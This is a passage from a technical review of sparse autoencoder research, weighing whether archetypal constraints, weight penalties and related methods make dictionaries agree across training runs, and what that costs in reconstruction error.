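| Paulo and Belrose | yes | no |
| Song and colleagues | yes | no |
| Fel and colleagues (archetypal SAEs) | no | yes |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | yes | no |
| Lim and colleagues | yes | no |
| Braun and colleagues | yes | yes |

The objection assumes that Fel and colleagues used the same centroids for every seed in their main experiments, which seems likely. They describe clustering the whole data set to obtain $C$ and don't mention repeating this for each seed, which would have taken a lot of computation with 250 million activations. They also report a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the data instead of the seed. If they recomputed the centroids each time, those archetypal runs started from different dictionaries, which would partly answer the objection. But they don't say whether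 they recomputed them, and they give no separate scores for these runs.

Runs that start at a distance of zero can only stay together or drift apart, so their agreement can't increase. If they stay together, the encoder's initial weights and the batch order hardly matter once the decoder's starting point is fixed, but this doesn't show that the data would lead other starting points to the same dictionary.

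### An ordinary SAE with the same start

Brzozowski and Chung began with a small notebook example published by Fel and colleagues, which trains SAEs on DINOv2 activations from images of a single class, rabbits. They repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, using text from Wikipedia, and subtracted the mean activation in both cases. Each figure below is the Hungarian distance between one pair of runs after 20 epochs, so a lower figure means closer agreement.

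| SAE | Initial decoder | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | random, different in each run | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Archetypal, constraint disabled | shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary TopK | shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The last two rows are identical because they describe the same SAE. To disable the constraint, Brzozowski and Chung froze $W$, removed the bound on $\Lambda$ and started $\Lambda$ at the centroids. The dictionary is then an unrestricted matrix that starts at $C$, like the decoder of an ordinary SAE that starts from the centroids. With the same random numbers, the two programs perform the same calculations. Brzozowski and Chung point out this equivalence, which means that their two ablations are a single experiment.

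On DINOv2, the shared start lowers the distance from 0.433 to 0.068, and adding the constraint raises it to 0.243. The constraint therefore isn't necessary for agreement when runs share a start, and here it reduced agreement. Brzozowski and Chung don't explain why. Small differences between runs may have a larger effect because a single gradient step on $W$ changes an atom's weights on many centroids at once. The ablation removes the convex-hull constraint and the relaxation bound together, so it can't separate their effects.

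The scores for ordinary SAEs agree well with earlier work. A distance of 0.433 means an average cosine of 0.567, close to the 0.542 that Fel and colleagues found for TopK on DINOv2. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine is 0.80, compared with the 0.82 that Song and colleagues found for TopK.

The archetypal SAE, however, reaches an average cosine of only 0.757 on DINOv2, whereas Fel and colleagues reported 0.927. Centring can explain part of this difference, since adding back the shared offset that Brzozowski and Chung measured among DINOv2 centroids would raise 0.757 to about 0.83. The rest may come from the much smaller data set or the shorter training. Whatever the cause, the effect that Brzozowski and Chung analysed is weaker than the one Fel and colleagues reported.

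On Pythia-160M, the archetypal constraint and a shared starting dictionary together made little difference to agreement. Archetypal runs with identical starting dictionaries ended 0.170 apart, and ordinary runs with unrelated ones ended 0.200 apart. With one pair of runs for each condition, the difference could be chance.

### Runs that start apart

None of the ablations apply the constraint to runs with different starting dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung ran that test separately, and only on Pythia-160M. They drew $W$ and $\Lambda$ at random for each seed, so the runs shared only the centroids. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, $k = 20$ and $\delta = 1$ on 50 million tokens. Every 100 steps, they measured the nearest-neighbour distance between the two runs, $1 - \text{MMCS}$.

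The archetypal runs started 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart. Ordinary TopK runs with random starts ended closer together, about 0.17 apart, so both kinds of SAE stabilise.

Brzozowski and Chung say that the archetypal runs converged at roughly half the rate of the ordinary ones. Two random dictionaries of this size are about 0.87 apart, so the ordinary runs moved about 0.70 closer together and the archetypal runs about 0.53, three-quarters as much. However, the archetypal runs ended twice as far apart, at about 0.34 compared with 0.17.

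This is direct evidence against the constraint making runs converge, but the random start may have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. With $W$ equal to the identity, each atom begins at a centroid. If the random weights in a row of $W$ are spread over all 4,096 centroids, the centroids mostly cancel, and their average is only a few per cent as long as a typical centroid. The random part $\Lambda$ may then determine most of an atom's initial direction. The initial distance of 0.88 is consistent with this because it is close to the value for unrelated random directions.

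To turn such an atom into a useful one, training has to concentrate the row's weight on a few suitable centroids or rely on $\Lambda$, whose rows can't be longer than $\delta$. An ordinary decoder has neither restriction. Random initialisation therefore removes both the shared start and the good start, and the loss of either could explain the slower convergence.

Latents that failed to train could also explain the gap. If the working latents of the archetypal runs agreed as well as those of the ordinary runs, about a quarter of all latents would have to have stayed near their random starting directions to raise the average distance from 0.17 to 0.35. Brzozowski and Chung used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, but they don't report how many stayed dead.

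The training was also short. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, most of the latents that eventually recurred were not yet stable after 50 million tokens. The learning rate in Brzozowski and Chung's experiment began to fall after 80% of the training steps, so a curve may flatten near the end before reaching its final level. They acknowledge that longer training could change the order of the conditions. The constraint may slow convergence without changing what the runs converge to.

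Brzozowski and Chung report a third curve from the same experiment, in which archetypal runs that shared their initial dictionary stayed at a distance of zero throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the ablation on the same model and layer, where such runs ended 0.170 apart. The two experiments use different text, training lengths and distance measures, but these differences don't obviously explain a distance of exactly zero. Two runs that also started with the same encoder weights and used the same batch order would stay at zero, because they would be identical.

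Brzozowski and Chung suggest that the relaxation bound keeps the distance below $2\delta$. This can't explain the agreement, because $\delta$ limits only $\Lambda$, and the two runs can still learn different $W$. Moreover, when $\delta = 1$, the proposed limit is 2, the largest possible cosine distance between two vectors.

### A fairer test

The experiments cover one class of images and one layer of one language model. Brzozowski and Chung took their settings from the example code and did not try other dictionary sizes, levels of sparsity or values of $\delta$. The constraint might help in some of the settings they did not test, including the full ImageNet data on which Fel and colleagues based their claim. They also have a stake in the outcome, because they proposed a competing method in *Aligned Training*, which fixes the dot product between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at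 one. However, they have published the code for their ablations.

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and no independent group appears to have repeated either side's experiments. *Beyond SAEs* credits the archetypal constraint with improving consistency but does not include it among the six kinds of SAE it tests. It also warns that studies of different remedies use different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures, so it is unclear whether the reported gains would hold in a matched comparison.

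A fairer test would give each seed its own k-means run, preferably on its own sample of activations, and still start $W$ as the identity. This would keep the good starting point but stop the seeds from sharing it. Ordinary TopK SAEs would start from the same pairs of centroid sets. Researchers would then measure the distance between the two dictionaries in each pair before training, at regular intervals during training, and at the end.

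The initial distance matters because separate k-means runs may already produce similar centroids. If the archetypal runs stay at that distance, the agreement comes from k-means. If they move closer together more than the ordinary SAEs do, the constraint produces the agreement. If the ordinary SAEs do so more, the objection about random weights would no longer apply to Brzozowski and Chung's conclusion.

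Separate centroids would also give each archetypal run a slightly different convex hull. Sharing one large set of centroids and starting each run from a different random selection of them would avoid this. With 2,000 atoms and 32,000 centroids, as in Fel and colleagues' setup, two random selections would share only about 6% of their atoms. Brzozowski and Chung could not have done this in their trajectory experiment because it had as many atoms as centroids, so every selection would give the same dictionary in a different order.

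The result would matter to users of the method. According to the software's documentation, Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, users should supply the anchoring points themselves, preferably k-means centres. Two groups that cluster the same model's activations separately would start with different dictionaries, and no published figure shows how well their results would agree.

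The shared start may also have helped with Fel and colleagues' other results. Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about whether archetypal SAEs recover better concepts, and the object-collage test doesn't measure agreement between runs. K-means alone scored 0.76 to 0.77 on that test, below TopK and far below the archetypal versions. But k-means assigns each image to a single cluster, and every collage contains four objects, so centroids could still be a good starting point. Running the test on a TopK SAE that starts from centroids would settle whether they are.

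### How much crowding could add

Two dictionaries can also score well because all their atoms lie close to the same few directions, which makes even unrelated atoms similar. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.9 for RA-SAE, compared with 141.6 for TopK. The low rank makes this explanation possible, but we can't determine from it how high two unrelated dictionaries would score.

At one extreme, the atoms are concentrated along a single direction, which accounts for 17% of their total squared length, and the rest of each atom points in a random direction. An atom's best match among 2,000 unrelated atoms would then have a cosine of about 0.27, compared with about 0.13 for dictionaries with no concentration. This concentration would leave most of RA-SAE's score of 0.927 unexplained.

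At the other extreme, nearly all of the atoms' length lies in about six dimensions. Among two thousand random directions in a six-dimensional space, the one nearest to any given atom has a cosine of about 0.95 with it. One-to-one matching would lower the average somewhat, but unrelated dictionaries could still score about as high as RA-SAE does.

Fel and colleagues also report an effective rank of 310 for RA-SAE and 372 for TopK. These values don't rule out such extreme crowding, because effective rank gives a lot of weight to directions in which the atoms extend only slightly. A dictionary with a stable rank of 5.9 and an effective rank of 310 could still have about 96% of its squared length in six dimensions.

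The real dictionary is probably less crowded than that, because RA-SAE explains 89% of the variance in the activations. That would be difficult if its atoms lay almost entirely in six dimensions, unless the activations did too. Still, these summary statistics are consistent with a wide range of chance levels.

Researchers could measure the chance level instead. Lim and colleagues checked their matches by randomly rotating one of the two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair passed the threshold of 0.7. For RA-SAE, a random rotation would also turn the two dictionaries' crowded directions away from each other, making the chance level look too low. A better baseline would use random atoms whose spread in each direction matches that of the trained atoms.

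### Reproducible results and identifiable features

Starting every run from the same data-derived dictionary is a reasonable way to make results reproducible. Two laboratories that want to discuss the same latents need the same list, and sharing a set of centroids may be a convenient way to get nearly that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that starting from centroids also reduces how much training has to change the dictionary, because the atoms begin near dense regions of the activations. Centroids are less arbitrary than a random starting dictionary, although k-means itself usually starts randomly.

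For reproducibility alone, publishing the trained SAE works even better, because everyone who downloads it has the same features. But this isn't evidence that the features are correct, and agreement between runs with a shared starting point is weak evidence for a similar reason. In the earlier example of activations spread evenly over a plane, two runs that start with their atoms at the same angle would finish at that angle and agree perfectly, even though every other angle fits the data equally well.

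Agreement between runs is better evidence that they recovered the true dictionary when the runs start independently. On synthetic data, *Beyond SAEs* measured how similar the dictionaries of separate runs were and how well they matched the true dictionary. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90 across methods, dictionary sizes and distributions of feature frequency. A shared start could break this relationship, because it can raise agreement even when training recovers almost none of the true atoms.

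The same problem can arise when researchers share a seed for convenience, as Google DeepMind did in Gemma Scope. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues used Hungarian matching to match features between adjacent layers in SAEs for Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose suspect that these matches depend on the shared seed.

SAEs of the same size that use the same seed normally begin with the same random decoder, so latent 500 in one layer's SAE has the same initial direction as latent 500 in the next layer's SAE. The two SAEs also train on similar activations, because each layer of a language model adds to the output of the one before. The two latents may therefore learn similar features partly because they started with the same direction. If so, matched latents could still represent the same concept, but the success rate would overstate how well the method works on SAEs that different groups trained independently.

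One can test whether the shared starting point still influences the result, without retraining, by counting the matched pairs that have the same position in both dictionaries. A one-to-one matching between two unrelated dictionaries produces about one such pair on average, whatever their size, so hundreds or thousands would show an influence. For archetypal SAEs, the same count would show how many atoms are still matched with the atom that began at the same centroid.

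## What agreement costs in reconstruction error

Agreement between runs is easy to get if reconstruction doesn't matter. If every run freezes the same 16,384 random directions as its decoder and trains only the encoder, the dictionaries agree perfectly, but their atoms don't depend on the data. A dictionary that contains a given feature needs only one atom to reconstruct an activation consisting of that feature alone. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random atoms typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with that activation, so it explains only about 2% of the activation's squared length.

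An agreement score should therefore be reported with the R² of the same runs, which is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their earlier paper, that even a highly consistent dictionary can yield explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model. On synthetic data, the true features are known, so one can check a dictionary against them directly.

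### Why a constraint can hurt or help

A constraint can't lower the minimum training loss, because it only rules out some SAEs. But training rarely reaches the minimum, with or without a constraint, so a constraint that keeps training away from bad solutions can lower the reconstruction error of the trained SAE.

Changing the sparsity rule can improve reconstruction while reducing agreement. On layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the features of a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of other runs. This SAE used 62 active latents on average and had an R² of 0.833. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents had an R² of 0.892, but only 52% of its features were stable. Among TopK SAEs, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased R² from 0.862 to 0.902 and lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%.

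Part of the L1 SAE's lower R² may come from the penalty shrinking the codes, which worsens the reconstruction even if all the atoms point in the right directions. Recomputing the codes without the penalty, with the dictionary held fixed, would show how much of the gap remains.

Agreement can also be higher without a higher reconstruction error. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents per token had the same R² as the TopK SAE with $k = 80$, but 60% of its features were stable, compared with 50% for the TopK SAE. The higher stability came with 13 more active latents per token, so any comparison of two methods has to hold sparsity fixed as well as error.

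### The two interventions side by side

The table compares each intervention with an ordinary SAE from the same study. For the L2 penalty, agreement is the share of alive latents that meet the strict criterion. For the archetypal constraint, it is the average cosine after Hungarian matching.

| Intervention and data | Strength | Agreement, without → with | R², without → with | Surviving latents |
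|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty, MNIST, tied start | λ = 10⁻⁵ | 1.74% → 22.5% | not reported | about 56% |
| L2 penalty, Pythia-70M, $k = 40$ | λ = 10⁻⁴ | under 2% → about 35% | not reported | about 10% |
| RA-SAE, DINOv2, all of ImageNet | δ not stated | 0.542 → 0.927 | 0.895 → 0.893 | nearly all |
| RA-SAE, DINOv2, rabbit images | δ from the example code | 0.567 → 0.757 | 0.573 → 0.542 | not reported |
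| RA-SAE, Pythia-160M | δ from the example code | 0.800 → 0.830 | 0.937 → 0.758 | not reported |

The third row comes from Fel and colleagues and the last two from Brzozowski and Chung. The gains in agreement in these three rows may come largely from the archetypal runs' shared starting point.

The difference between the two experiments looks larger in terms of unexplained variance, which rose from 10.5% to 10.7% in the ImageNet experiment but nearly quadrupled on Pythia-160M, from 6.3% to 24.2%. An ordinary SAE that started from the same centroids left 8.6% unexplained, so most of the increase on Pythia came from the constraint rather than the starting point.

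### Why the archetypal constraint was cheap on ImageNet and expensive on Pythia

The drop to 0.758 must come from training that didn't find a better dictionary. On centred activations like those Brzozowski and Chung use, the constraint doesn't limit which dictionaries a TopK SAE can represent, apart from their overall scale. Their own explanation therefore doesn't account for the drop. They regard the loss as the default result of any constraint, since restricting the possible dictionaries can only reduce what an SAE can reconstruct unless the constraint happens to suit the data.

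That is not very surprising, since an atom starts with all its weight on a single centroid, and gradient descent would have to spread that weight over thousands of centroids to free the atom completely. Several differences between the two studies could make this matter more on Pythia.

One possible difference is the number of centroids per atom. Fel and colleagues used 32,000 centroids for 2,000 atoms because that number brought the reconstruction error close to that of an unconstrained SAE. Brzozowski and Chung list full settings only for their trajectory experiment, which used 4,096 centroids, computed from 500,000 tokens, for 4,096 atoms. If their ablation used similar settings, each atom had far fewer useful centroids to mix.

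The relaxation bound, which Fel and colleagues introduced to improve reconstruction, may also have been tighter in practice. Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean without rescaling, and a correction of length 1 barely changes an atom many times longer.

Training length differs greatly between the two studies. Fel and colleagues trained on about 250 million activations for 50 epochs, while Brzozowski and Chung trained for 20 epochs on much smaller data sets. If their rabbit images are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they would have had about 250,000 activations at most, and their SAE would have seen some 2,500 times fewer examples. Even the ordinary SAE reached an R² of only 0.573 on those images. Short training can't fully explain the Pythia results, since the ordinary SAE did very well there, but a constrained decoder may need longer training to reconstruct as well.

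Sparsity could also matter. The ImageNet SAEs had about 200 active latents per activation. With that many atoms to combine in 768 dimensions, a reconstruction can be accurate even if individual atoms are badly placed. Brzozowski and Chung's trajectory experiment allowed only 20 active latents, so each atom's position matters more.

Nobody has varied these settings one at a time. The easiest first experiment would be to sweep $\delta$ on Pythia, measuring $\delta$ relative to the typical length of a centroid. If R² returns to about 0.91 while the agreement stays the same, the reported drop in R² was mostly due to the units of $\delta$.

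### What the L2 study reports about reconstruction

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook give no R² for the SAEs whose agreement they measured. For MNIST, they show box plots of the squared error on 250 images. For Pythia-70M, they show radar plots of four benchmark scores, one of which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. These scores are normalised, so the radar plots show which SAE did better but not how much error the penalty added.

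They do report that penalised SAEs often lie on the Pareto frontier of these benchmarks, meaning that no other SAE in the comparison does at least as well on every score and better on one. This does not guarantee good reconstruction, because an SAE with the best score for removing spurious correlations can be on the frontier even if it reconstructs worse than all the others.

Some algebra limits how large the cost can be, at least in principle. Let $E(\theta)$ be the average reconstruction error of an SAE with weights $\theta$, and $P(\theta)$ the sum of its squared weights. Let $\theta_0$ minimise $E$ and $\theta_\lambda$ minimise $E + \lambda P$. Since $\theta_\lambda$ does at least as well as $\theta_0$ on the penalised loss,

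$$0 \;\le\; E(\theta_\lambda) - E(\theta_0) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big[P(\theta_0) - P(\theta_\lambda)\big].$$

With unit-length decoder vectors, only the encoder's weights contribute to the difference on the right. If the 16,384 encoder vectors of the unpenalised SAE have a length of about one, the difference is at most about 16,384, so $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ can add at most about 1.6 to the average squared error. This increase is negligible if the activations have a total variance of 300, but severe if they have a variance of 5. The bound also assumes that training finds both minima, so it can't replace a measurement. Anyone could compute the missing R² from the released SAEs without training new ones.

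### Fixing the encoder–decoder product

Some methods are supposed to raise agreement without worsening reconstruction. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung fix the dot product between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at one. They motivate this with an SAE that has a single latent, encoder vector $w$, decoder vector $a$ and no biases. It reconstructs $x$ exactly only if $x = (w\cdot x)\,a$. So $x$ must be a multiple of $a$, and substituting $x = ca$ gives $w \cdot a = 1$.

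In ordinary SAEs, they find that this product has a distribution with two peaks, one of them near zero. Latents with a higher product are more likely to have a close match in a larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and tend to have somewhat better explanations (0.32). Their method gives every latent a product of exactly one by training a free vector $v_i$ and computing the encoder vector from it:

$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i\cdot a_i}{\|a_i\|^2}\,a_i .$$

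This sets the part of $w_i$ that lies along the atom and leaves everything perpendicular to it free. It adds no hyperparameters.

The comparison between aligned and ordinary SAEs used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and 50 million training tokens. For ReLU SAEs, the aligned version reconstructed better at equal sparsity on both models at every dictionary size. About 20% of the latents in the small ordinary ReLU SAEs were dead, compared with almost none in the aligned ones. This reconstruction advantage remained in a run on Gemma with 500 million tokens.

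A constraint can help reconstruction, as the comparison with weight tying shows. Weight tying makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, so with unit-length atoms every tied SAE also satisfies the alignment constraint, and every aligned SAE is one that ordinary training could have found. The best ordinary SAE therefore can't be worse than the best aligned one, which in turn can't be worse than the best tied one. In practice, the tied SAEs reconstructed worse than the ordinary ones, but the aligned SAEs reconstructed better, so ordinary training must have stopped well short of its optimum.

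Some of the gain for ReLU SAEs may come from undoing the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. For a latent that represents one signal of size $s$, the L1 loss is lowest when the product is $1 - \lambda_{\text{sparse}}/2s$, and the constraint forbids any value below one. Brzozowski and Chung treat shrinkage as a separate problem, but it overlaps with theirs at least in this simple case. TopK SAEs don't have this shrinkage, and the method improved their reconstruction at only some sparsity levels.

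There is less evidence on agreement. For SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma, Brzozowski and Chung plot the nearest-neighbour distance between two runs during training. Aligned runs are closer together than unaligned runs from early in training, and the difference grows, but Brzozowski and Chung don't report final figures. They attribute the result to the constraint removing a rotational degree of freedom. But the constraint removes only one degree of freedom per latent, out of 2,304 in each encoder vector, and it doesn't restrict the decoder.

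Dead latents might explain more. The distance averages over all latents, and in this setting a latent that never trained has a cosine of about 0.1 with its nearest neighbour in the other run. If 20% of latents were dead and the rest matched at 0.8, reviving the dead ones would raise the average from 0.66 to 0.8 without improving any existing match. The method may also just make training converge faster. The agreement curves cover TopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, and in other studies many latents were not yet stable at that point.

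### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues change the parts of a TopK SAE that violate the assumptions of sparse coding theory. Their first change allows negative codes by keeping the $k$ entries with the largest absolute value (AbsTopK). An ordinary TopK SAE needs two opposite atoms to represent a direction that can occur with either sign.

They then add a penalty on similar atoms that are likely to be active together, as a practical substitute for the restricted isometry property. For each input, they take the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents with the largest values before sparsification. The penalty is

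$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|} - 1 \;=\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i\neq j}} \cos^2(a_i,a_j),$$

where $G_S$ contains the cosines between the atoms in $S$. SAEs with AbsTopK and this penalty are called iSAEs. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs satisfy the corresponding condition, have sufficiently varied codes and reconstruct almost every input to within a small error, then their dictionaries and codes nearly match. The mismatch goes to zero as the error does.

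The last change, which gives the iSAE-ME, replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. This addresses the limits of one-step encoders but requires a large matrix, with one entry for every pair of latents. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, the matrix has about 17 million entries, while the encoder and decoder together have only 6 million weights. For 65,536 latents, it would have more than 4 billion entries.

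On synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the full method has an error of 0.001, and the matched atoms of two runs have an average cosine of 0.999. The corresponding figures for TopK are 0.447 and 0.606, but this setup puts TopK at a disadvantage. The true codes are positive or negative with equal probability, so a TopK SAE would need 8,192 atoms to represent them, and it has half that many. Switching to AbsTopK alone raised agreement to 0.935.

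The results on real activations are less favourable. All SAEs in the table have 4,096 latents and $k = 40$. The error is relative to inputs of length one. Agreement is the average absolute cosine after Hungarian matching. Code overlap is the number of matched latents that both runs activate on the same input, divided by the number that at least one run activates.

| SAE | Pythia-160M: error | agreement | code overlap | DINOv2: error | agreement | code overlap |
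|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The iSAE-ME has the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement across seeds on both models, even though its codes and atoms have all the properties that the theory requires. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle to agreement. A more flexible encoder may also let more dictionaries fit the data about equally well, which would lower agreement even with perfect optimisation.

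AbsTopK raises agreement but also modestly increases reconstruction error. Allowing codes of both signs can't itself cause the extra error, because it only adds to the codes available for a given dictionary. Either the one-step encoder must be producing worse codes, or training must be finding worse atoms.

The penalty works as designed, but it doesn't increase agreement between dictionaries. On Pythia, it lowers the measured overlap among likely co-active atoms from 0.183 to 0.114. The expected value for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions is 79/768, or 0.103, so these atoms are almost as well separated as random ones. Yet agreement falls slightly on both models, and code overlap improves only on DINOv2. The theorem doesn't guarantee better agreement here because it requires a small reconstruction error, and an error of 0.179 means that the typical residual is over 40% as long as the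 input.

### Pooling features across seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues built one dictionary from many runs instead of changing the training objective. They collected the atoms of several independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and estimated how often each remaining atom reappears in other runs. They then initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms most likely to reappear and trained it briefly.

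The pooled SAE's R² was close to that of an ordinary SAE. A dictionary made from the least reproducible atoms did much worse, and one made from a random sample fell in between. Stable features dominated the selection with only a modest number of source runs. The pooled SAE was also competitive with a standard TopK SAE on interpretability benchmarks.

This is better evidence than agreement between runs that share a starting point, because each atom was selected for recurring in runs that began with different weights. But the selection rule guarantees much of the stability, so the more informative result is that reproducible atoms alone reconstruct the activations about as well as before. This is consistent with the GPT-2 result, where removing unstable features had little effect.

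Further training partly undoes the selection. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the pooled SAE, some of its features drifted towards directions that reappear less often. A few less reproducible directions therefore seem to lower the reconstruction loss, and an SAE trained for longer might lose some of its stability. They say that pooling avoids the trade-off only in this construction, and that no single training objective has been shown to avoid it. Pooling also requires training several SAEs to obtain one.

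### Training SAEs to resemble each other

Mutual Feature Regularization puts agreement directly into the loss. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train $N$ SAEs in parallel and add the penalty

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\text{MMCS}(W^{(i)},W^{(j)})\big),$$

where $W^{(i)}$ is the weight matrix of SAE $i$. They also reinitialise an SAE if too many of its latents stay inactive early in training.

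In theory, this kind of agreement doesn't have to increase reconstruction error. If all $N$ SAEs are copies of the one with the lowest error, the penalty is zero and no SAE reconstructs any worse. But the penalty is zero for any dictionary that all $N$ SAEs share, so it doesn't favor one among dictionaries that fit equally well, and two groups could each agree on a different one. Because agreement within a group is partly imposed by the penalty, a fair measurement would compare SAEs from groups that trained separately.

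Marks and colleagues justify the penalty with an experiment on synthetic data, in which 512 known features share 256 dimensions. They trained two ordinary TopK SAEs and found that latents with a close match in the other SAE also tended to have a close match among the true features, with a correlation of 0.625. However, a cluster of rarely active latents, about 15 per SAE in some runs and about 5 in others, closely matched latents in the other SAE but no true feature. Reinitialising the SAEs with many inactive latents shrank the cluster and raised the correlation to 0.668.

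With the penalty added to reinitialisation, the SAEs recovered more of the true features than ordinary SAEs did, and the misleading cluster disappeared. The penalty itself contributed little to reconstruction, since the final error differed by only 2.4% between reinitialisation alone and the full method.

Marks and colleagues report reconstruction errors up to 21% lower than those of ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, and up to 7% lower on recordings of brain activity. They trained the GPT-2 SAEs on only 2 million tokens, hundreds of times fewer than most of the studies above used. After so little training, a method that only speeds up training would also show lower error, even if it didn't improve the final result.

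### An experiment that would measure the trade-off

None of these studies measures agreement, reconstruction and recovery of known features for both interventions under the same conditions. Synthetic data would make that possible. Nelson and colleagues' scale of 4,096 true atoms in 768 dimensions would be suitable, but the codes should be non-negative so that TopK can represent them. Each data point could combine 20 atoms, some common and some rare. About 300 atoms should lie in a shared 20-dimensional subspace, where the spark condition fails and the data determine the atoms poorly if at all.

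Every SAE would use TopK with the correct $k$ and, except in the size controls below, start with 8,192 latents. The L2 penalty needs at least six strengths, including zero, expressed relative to the variance of the data. The archetypal constraint needs about five values of $\delta$, expressed relative to the typical length of a centroid. As in the fairer test of the archetypal constraint, each seed should have its own centroids, and as a control, ordinary SAEs should start from those same centroids.

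Each penalised SAE also needs an unpenalised control that starts with as many latents as the penalty leaves alive (a latent is alive if it fires).

For every setting, the results should include:

- R² and the number of alive latents;
- agreement between runs, by the strict criterion and relative to chance;
- the share of true atoms that the dictionary contains, and the share of latents that match no true atom;
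- R² with codes from orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that picks atoms one at a time, to separate a bad dictionary from a bad encoder.

Researchers should record these values throughout training. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments, a standard SAE's similarity to the true dictionary peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63 as training continued.

The experiment would take 136 runs, with eight seeds for each of six values of $\lambda$, five size controls, five values of $\delta$ and the ordinary SAEs with centroid starts. A run of 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU in *Aligned Training*, so all the runs would take roughly 30 hours at that length, or 12 days with ten times as much data.

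The informative comparison is between SAEs with the same R² and number of alive latents. If an intervention raises both agreement and the recovery of true atoms in this comparison, it helps training find the right dictionary. But if the size controls do equally well, the benefit comes from having fewer latents. If agreement rises among latents in the shared subspace but they get no closer to the true atoms, the intervention has only made every run converge to the same arbitrary solution.
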